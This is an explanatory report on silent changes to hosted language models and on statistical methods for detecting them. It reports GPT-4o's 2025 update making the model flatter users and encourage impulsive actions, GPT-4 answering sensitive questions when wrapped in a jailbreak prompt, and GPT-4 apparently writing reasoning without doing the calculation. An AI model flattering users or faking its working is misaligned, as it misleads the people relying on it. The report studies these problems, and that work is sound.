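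Anthropic makes no such promise for its other models. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number served. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of its character and partly because researchers found it interesting to study. A less popular model could matter just as much to science, for example if hundreds of papers used it.

A developer could let independent groups repeat old work by loading an archived model for a week or two at announced times, which should cost much less than keeping it online all year. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, although it says it is still working out when and how to offer older models.

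OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown could restore all three operations as well, but only for the customer who obtains it. OpenAI's documentation gives no price, time limit or rules for who qualifies. In 2023, by contrast, researchers who wanted to keep using Codex could apply through a form. A company could use dedicated capacity to keep a product running while it tests a replacement. A second group that wanted to repeat a test independently would need its own arrangement or permission to use the first group's access.

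## What changes behind a fixed model name

A hosted model can change long before its developer retires it, so that it no longer behaves as it did when researchers tested it. Abraham and Bucknall sort the possible changes into model, system and surface layers. Following one test question through a typical service shows what each layer contains, though the details and the order of the steps vary between providers.

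### The path of one request

A researcher can type a question into an app or send it through an API, a choice that belongs to the *surface layer*. An app has its own instructions and settings, and some services switch to another model partway through a conversation.

The question then enters the *system layer*, which is everything the provider runs around the weights. Routing software picks a server and sometimes the model. A safety filter may block the question. The service puts a *system prompt*, its standing instructions to the model, before the researcher's text. It also decides which tools the model may use, such as web search, and sets a reasoning budget, which limits how much working the model can write out before it answers. A change to any of these can change a test score.

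The *model layer* is the weights. A provider can train them further or swap them for a smaller model trained to imitate the original. It can also store them at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. The resulting rounding errors are usually tiny, but when two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. A second filter may then check the answer before the researcher receives it.

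The researcher sees only the finished text. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the providers they examined disclosed in API responses which route a request had taken.

An app can change a great deal while the weights and the API stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, and fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task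 needed more. In one later evaluation, performance dropped by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings on 1 March, 1 April and 18 April therefore tested three different systems. These changes would not have affected the same tests run through the API. Not all of the changes were silent, since Anthropic had explained the new reasoning default in a message inside the product.

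### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of behaviour drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It covered four kinds of task when first published in July and eight in a later, extended version. The table gives the extended version's results in per cent, with March first and June second.

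| Task | What counted | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prime and 500 composite numbers: is this number prime? | Correct answer | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| 500 intervals: how many "happy" numbers are there? | Correct answer | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| 1,506 opinion survey questions | Any opinion given | 97.6 → 22.1 | up 2 points |
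| 50 programming problems | Code passes exactly as written | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| Questions that require several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2 → 37.8 | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct answer | 86.6 → 82.4 | down 0.8 points |
| 467 visual puzzles | Exact match | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

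The changes go in both directions, and a lower rate is not always worse. GPT-4 was not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, and it also became harder to trick into answering them. When the researchers put the same questions inside a popular prompt for getting around safety training, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

Random variation explains little of this. On the opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of its June version on 7.0%, whereas the March and June versions gave different answers to 27%. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than one point even though 27.9% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected many old mistakes and made about as many new ones.

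Chen and colleagues traced many of the differences to how well GPT-4 followed instructions. They had asked both versions to work through the number problems step by step, but GPT-4's answers to the prime questions averaged 638 characters in March and four in June, about the length of "[No]". In a separate test on 200 paper abstracts, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it used the brackets but kept capitalising the first letter.

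### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Many people read the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, where they distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come mainly from the long and expensive first stage of training, while developers regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper training afterwards. A model may have a capability and still not show it in response to a particular prompt. In their view, the study showed changed behaviour and gave no evidence of lost capability.

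The critics' main target was the prime-number test. In its first form, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Fortune (2023). But without doing any arithmetic, a model can get full marks on such a test by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite".

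Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They interpreted this to mean that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

The extended study added its own 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 still scored 84.0% in March. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of numbers probably accounts for much of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5.

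If GPT-4 still recognised 97.6% of the primes in March, an overall score of 84.0% means it recognised about 70% of the composites. A model that answered "composite" only when the last digit ruled out a prime would have caught about 67% of them. The revised score is therefore close to what that shortcut would produce, although this doesn't prove that GPT-4 used it.

The two sides also disagree about GPT-4's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound. In one of these answers, on whether 19,997 is prime, GPT-4 listed the primes up to 139 and declared that none of them divides it, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as pretending to do the calculation. They concede that the line between pretending and calculating is blurry, and that the June version had stopped writing out steps altogether.

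The dispute over the programming test was easier to settle. By June, GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code so that it would display properly in a chat window. The researchers submitted the code with these marks, which made it fail, and scored it as wrong. Because they had published all the answers, other people could rescore them. A post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that 35 of the 50 June answers passed without the marks, compared with five in the original scoring and 26 in March. The extended study reports the same correction, from 10% to 70%. So GPT-4's code had, if anything, improved, though 50 problems are too few to be sure.

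Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study couldn't support the claim that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics or programming, but the old scores still no longer held. A benchmark score records how a model behaved with a certain prompt and scoring rule. Someone who repeated the programming test in June with the original rule would have got 10% instead of 52%, regardless of what GPT-4 could still do.

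### Two snapshots or one changing model?

Chen and colleagues' study is weaker evidence of silent updates than its title suggests. They explain that they compared the two major versions of each model that OpenAI's API offered at the time, which were dated snapshots from March and June. The results therefore show that two versions of GPT-4 behaved differently, not that either version changed after its release.

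OpenAI had denied making such changes. When customers complained in the spring of 2023 that GPT-4 was deteriorating, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that the company did not change API models without telling customers: "The models are static there." Willison (2023), who recorded the statement on 5 June, pointed out that it didn't cover ChatGPT and suspected that models there changed much more often. Nothing in the study contradicts Kilpatrick. Testing his claim would have required sending the same questions to one snapshot on different dates and allowing for random variation.

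The differences between versions matter to anyone who uses a model through an alias or an app, because its behaviour can change from that of the March version to that of the June version on a day they didn't choose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Willison's suspicion about ChatGPT was right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's May 2024 launch, without changing the displayed name. Each update involved new training, mostly to change the model's personality and helpfulness.

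An update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The sycophancy came from the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. In its first explanation, which a user copied into the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it added that several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have combined with the new score to weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

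OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage and went ahead with the release. The company recognised the problem over the following weekend from user feedback and its own monitoring.

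Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to The Decoder (2025). A researcher who put the same questions to GPT-4o in ChatGPT every day that week could have received answers from the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again.

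OpenAI did not say what share of traffic was affected, but it had completed the release by Friday, so the new version presumably answered most or all GPT-4o requests in ChatGPT over the weekend. The company had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little detail. We know this much about the update because it went badly enough for users to complain. OpenAI has not published a similar account of the other GPT-4o updates, and a study that used the model in ChatGPT without recording dates can't be matched to a particular update.

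### Three faults at Anthropic

OpenAI had changed GPT-4o deliberately, but several Claude models got worse in August and September 2025 because of mistakes in the systems that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, none of which involved new training.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out two weeks later.

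About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and after that their next messages were likely to go there too. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it affected fewer than one in 200,000. Two groups testing the same version of Sonnet 4 on the same day could therefore have had different chances of getting a degraded answer, depending on where they bought access.

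On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that used Google's TPU chips. Models running on them occasionally gave high probability to words or symbols that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by this fault or the next one.

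The remaining fault came from numerical precision. To write a word, the service finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic's TPU software did some of this arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and some in 32-bit. The two calculations could give different answers for the most probable word, and that word was then sometimes dropped. Anthropic had patched one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the patch, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that user complaints fitted the same pattern.

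Users began complaining about the faults in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

A simple calculation shows why an ordinary benchmark would struggle to detect such a fault. Suppose a model normally scores s, scores s′ on degraded servers, and a share p of requests goes to those servers. The observed score is then

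(1 − p) × s + p × s′

If degraded servers scored 50% instead of the 62% in the invented example, the observed score would fall by only 0.1 points at the initial rate of 0.8%. In the worst hour it would fall by 1.9 points, to 60.1%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.5 points, so even the worst hour's drop could be mistaken for chance variation.

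Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and the causes it describes are consistent with that. It was also unusually open. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), carried dated notices during the investigation, and the final report lets researchers identify which of their results might be affected. But researchers got the dates weeks after the first fault began, and outsiders could not check the percentages. Developers choose which incidents to describe in this much detail, so the published cases show that such faults occur but not how common they are.

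### When the scoring tool changes

The instrument used to measure a model can also change. Many researchers used the Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, to measure how toxic a model's output is. It scores text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the API from time to time.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring old texts again. Because the texts were the same, any difference had to come from the scoring. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text fragments that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic replies. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the prompts toxic when the collection appeared in 2020. In February 2023 it rated only 11,676 of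 them toxic, a fall of about 46%. (The text of the paper says 49%, which doesn't match its table.)

They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was adding new models over time. HELM had been running for only about six months. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. More models changed rank than changed score because a model that moves up pushes others down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs.

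Perspective's drift also distorted comparisons between research methods. One technique for making models less toxic had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. If another team had scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with the published figure, it could have claimed an improvement of almost ten points for a method that was no better.

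This is stronger evidence of silent change than the GPT-4 study, because users of Perspective had no dated snapshots to choose from. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such a large shift. Jigsaw had an announcements group but warned that it couldn't notify users of every update.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, acknowledge that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded insults change and a toxicity detector that never changes gets worse at its job. They object that Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a full record of changes. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

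Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and record the date of scoring. They also suggest that a benchmark such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever it adds a model. If the scores have changed, the benchmark's operators should rescore every earlier model.

This remedy works only while the tool is running. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down on 31 December 2026, after which nobody can score a new model on the same scale as the old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can use these to study what the tool did and calibrate a replacement, but they don't include Perspective scores for new text.

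### Language models as graders

Researchers now often use one hosted model to grade the answers of another, because a person would take far longer. The score then depends partly on the grader's version. In the invented example, if one version of a grader gave model A its 62% and the next version gave model B its 71%, some of the nine-point difference may come from the change in grader.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested successive versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of scientific papers. The later version's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower for Opus, on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and 53 points lower for Gemini, on 60. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance can't explain the gap.

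Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a newer grader can be more lenient or stricter than the older version, so a correction that assumes newer graders are stricter would sometimes be wrong. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight models grade the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on specially constructed examples, but much less clearly so on ordinary proposals.

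The newer Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific explanation for each. About 59% of the selection would have changed if a team had used it to pick the top 30%. Adding or subtracting a few points can correct a grader that has become uniformly stricter or more lenient, but not one that ranks proposals in a different order or gives nearly all of them the same score.

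Smaller changes can also matter when models have similar scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ranked models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and then with Sonnet 4.6, and about five of the 45 model pairs changed order. Even with a fixed version, the grader sometimes reversed its verdict when asked again, on about 5% of items for one version and almost 15% for the other. A new grader can therefore also change how noisy the results are.

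All three papers compare named versions. Zhang and Yang fixed the exact weights, so a provider's hidden changes can't explain their results. But a researcher who requests a hosted grader by an alias could encounter the same kind of change halfway through a project.

Direct evidence of a hosted grader changing silently is harder to find. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, had every grader mark the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at a change of day and at the end. The results refuted its preregistered hypothesis about silent drift. Three checks can't rule out slower or briefer changes, but the result is some evidence against the idea that providers constantly tinker with their models. Between the Portuguese essays and the English ones, however, the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 reclassified it as a legacy model. The model refused all 12 check essays,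 so the study has no English marks from it.

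## Statistical tests for whether a hosted model has changed

Researchers who suspect a silent update can send the same prompts to a model on two dates and compare the answers. The *null hypothesis* is that each possible answer had the same probability on both dates, as we would expect if the model had not changed. A statistical test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level they chose in advance, often 5%.

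At the 5% significance level, about one in twenty tests of an unchanged model will raise a false alarm. A test can also miss a real change. Its *power*, the probability of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change, the number of samples and how much an unchanged model's answers vary. If a test has little power, a negative result is almost no evidence that the model stayed the same.

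### The noise floor

Most of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the service turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the *temperature*. Lowering it favours the highest-scoring tokens, and at 0 the service always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, but on hosted models it often doesn't.

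In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, a program may compute (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests at the same time.

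Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also change answers. The variation is worst in reasoning models, where it can also affect accuracy.

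People who run a model themselves can remove the batch noise, but users of a hosted model have to accept whatever noise the provider's system produces. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the group added the same fix to SGLang, its open-source software for serving models.

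Researchers may also be unable to turn off the deliberate randomness. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Earlier versions of the API return the same error if a request changes the default temperature on Claude 4.7 or a later model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, ignores the setting for Claude 4.7, so researchers who request temperature 0 get ordinary random answers without any warning. If they compare these with older answers collected at a true 0, they could mistake the extra randomness for a changed model.

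### Rerunning a benchmark

The obvious way to check a model is to run an old benchmark again and see whether the score has moved. Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions and the model gets 80% of them right. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 points.

Both scores have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 1.79 = 2.53 points. To count as a real change at the 95% level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 × 2.53 = 4.96 points.

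The test is even less sensitive than that suggests. If the model's true accuracy fell by exactly five points, the observed difference would exceed the threshold only about half the time. The fall would have to be about seven points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a one-point fall even half the time would take about 12,300 questions. In the earlier calculation, Anthropic's routing error lowered the score by less than two points even in its worst hour.

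This arithmetic assumes that each run used a separately drawn set of questions. If both runs use the same 500 questions, researchers can pair the results by question, which removes the variation from drawing an easy or hard set. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the questions whose results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If D results changed, the standard error of the difference is roughly √D / 500.

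If the two runs were unrelated, we would expect 32% of the questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 160, to change, which gives the same standard error as before, 2.53 points. If only 50 change, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the threshold to 2.8. If 20 change, the threshold is about 1.8 points. So pairing helps a lot when the model answers most questions consistently, and it only requires keeping the individual results.

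A paired comparison of total scores can still miss a large change if gains and losses cancel, as they did for GPT-3.5 on Chen and colleagues' medical questions. One remedy is to ask each question several times on both dates and compare accuracy question by question. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and estimated that asking all of them once an hour for a year would cost $332 at GPT-4.1's prices.

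Chauvin and colleagues report that a project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks are also an inefficient way to detect changes in a model, because scoring each answer only as right or wrong discards any change in wording and any replacement of one wrong answer by another.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, keep the whole answer. They measure the difference between two sets of answers with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

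MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt from the first set, z and z′ are two from the second, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. The authors' preferred k counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If the model is unchanged, two answers from different dates should be as similar as two from the same date, so the three terms cancel.

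For example, suppose two answers from the same date agree at 24% of positions on average, on either date, and two answers from different dates agree at 22.5%. Using shares instead of counts, the MMD is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.225 = 0.03. To test whether chance could produce this, researchers can pool the answers to each prompt, divide them randomly into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an MMD at least as large as the original MMD.

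In most of their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. With an average of ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of the models with lower numerical precision or a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It had much less power against the mildest loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could often detect a small amount of further training, even when the training used code and the test used Wikipedia. This is useful because people monitoring a hosted model can't know in advance what the provider will change.

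Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An *endpoint* is one model as offered by one provider, and these endpoints covered four Llama models at nine companies. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run each model themselves for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions.

The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. For the smaller Llama 3, Perplexity's answers were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5's were. No test cost more than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and reports that no provider received the results before publication.)

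These results show that services using the same model name can differ at a given time. The same method can detect changes over time if researchers compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. For closed models, they have to use earlier answers as the baseline because they can't run the weights themselves.

Other researchers have found the method less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method's power to detect reduced precision in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model by chance. It also found that different serving software could trigger a positive result with the same model. Such a result is a false alarm if the test is meant to check whether the weights are the same, but not if it is meant to check whether the service still behaves as it did.

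Different chips seem to matter less. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared a small Llama model on two types of graphics chip, and the MMD test detected a difference 14% of the time. It detected one at least 94% of the time when the comparison was with the same model at two commercial providers, so the providers' versions differed by much more than a change of chip would normally explain.

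### Tracking the probability of one token

A hosted model calculates a probability for every possible token before it outputs one, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues use these *log probabilities* to detect changes with a single token of output. Suppose a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 4,600 answers on each date for an even chance of detecting the change at the 95% level. If the API reports log probabilities, the tester sees the value move from −0.51 to −0.54 and only needs to establish that this is more than the usual rounding noise.

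Their method works as follows:

1. Send the letter "x" as the whole prompt and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Repeat this several times in each period, and average each candidate's log probability within the period. If a candidate is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences over all candidates. This gives the test statistic S.
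4. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times to find out how often chance alone would give an S at least as large.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, which slightly shifts its output probabilities on almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They trained some a little further, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by the probability that it would measure a larger difference between an original and an altered model than between the original and itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

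Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the repeated algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The first two scores are too close to rank with confidence because their margins of error overlap. A year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

The main drawback is that many APIs don't report log probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested, only 164 (23%) returned them. Access can also get worse. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI made each check more expensive by requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

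### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get much of this sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the top token leads the second by a score of d, and we ignore all the others, the temperature formula gives the top token a probability of

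1 / (1 + e^(−d / T))

At a tie, d = 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that would take a huge number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears. If the first token had already led by 1, it would appear every time at the low temperature, both before and after the change. The paper proves a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes impossible to detect on a prompt with one clear winner, but easier and easier to detect on almost any prompt with a tie.

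Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding creates them, and batch noise makes the answer vary from one request to the next. Outsiders can use this variation to find tied prompts. They send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each answer appears. Later checks use only three requests per prompt.

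Sending a single prompt three times would not be reliable, because if two answers are still equally likely, all three requests will return the same one a quarter of the time, which would look like a change. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts. In their live monitoring, they also flagged a change only if the average difference stayed above the threshold for at least four days after at least four days below it.

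The table compares the methods. The 2025 figures come from the first test of altered models. The 2026 figures come from a second test, which used nine models and included much subtler alterations. Costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the API must provide | 2025 score | 2025 cost | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 | Below 0.88 at every cost tried |
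| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 | 0.61 at $2.20; 0.88 at $67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 | Somewhat better than undecided prompts |
| Undecided prompts | Text at a temperature near 0 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.90 at $2.20 |

The first two methods switched order between the tests. One reason may be that the researchers also tried both at temperature 0 in 2026, which helped Model Equality Testing. Mostly the same people designed the newer methods and the benchmark, and all the models were small, so these scores are only a rough guide to how the methods would perform on a large commercial model, though a thousandfold difference in cost is unlikely to disappear.

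Both newer methods depend on features that providers can withhold. Undecided prompts work well only near temperature 0, which users of recent Claude models can't request. Amazon's versions of two OpenAI open-weight models didn't return their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. Of the 131 inexpensive endpoints in the 2026 study, 78% had at least one usable prompt.

Text-only tests still work on such models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. Models differ in which options they pick most often, even when the prompt asks for a random choice. Five such prompts, sent 250 times in total, were usually enough to distinguish any two of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The estimated cost of a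 test ranged from $0.003 to $0.048 across the four models the researchers priced. But they designed the test to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, and replacing one model with another is a much larger change than most silent updates.

### What monitoring has found

Continuous monitoring also produces many false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 a year on a model that never changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem because it compares many features of a model's writing at once, such as vocabulary and emotional tone. One of its solutions is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

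In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial API endpoints from ten providers by sending each one the letter "x" every hour. The monitoring lasted more than four months in total and about 83 days for the average endpoint. They compared each 24-hour period with the next. To be strict, they flagged a change only if S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

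They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Seven of the ten providers had at least one. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower.

No provider confirmed any particular change. The researchers wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Random noise is very unlikely to explain the 37 sudden shifts in output, but nobody outside the companies knows what caused them.

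The 2026 study had better confirmation for one of the changes it detected. The team sent undecided prompts to 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes in eight endpoints. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said that on 29 January the company began sending requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Together AI had announced the switch, so it was not a silent update, but the match shows that the method can detect a real change without prior information about it.

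Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study, 34 affected open-weight models. The study's sample of closed models wasn't representative, so the low count for them doesn't show that providers rarely change them. The study could include only endpoints that report log probabilities, and its ten providers didn't include Anthropic or Google. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together supplied 37 of the 189 endpoints and about a quarter of the observation time. If those endpoints had changed as often as the rest, we would expect about ten suspected changes among them, but the study found three, including one on xAI's Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o at Azure.

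That is some evidence that these companies' closed models were more stable than hosted open-weight ones. But endpoints at one company share software and hardware, so they are not independent observations. Companies that report log probabilities may also differ from those that don't.

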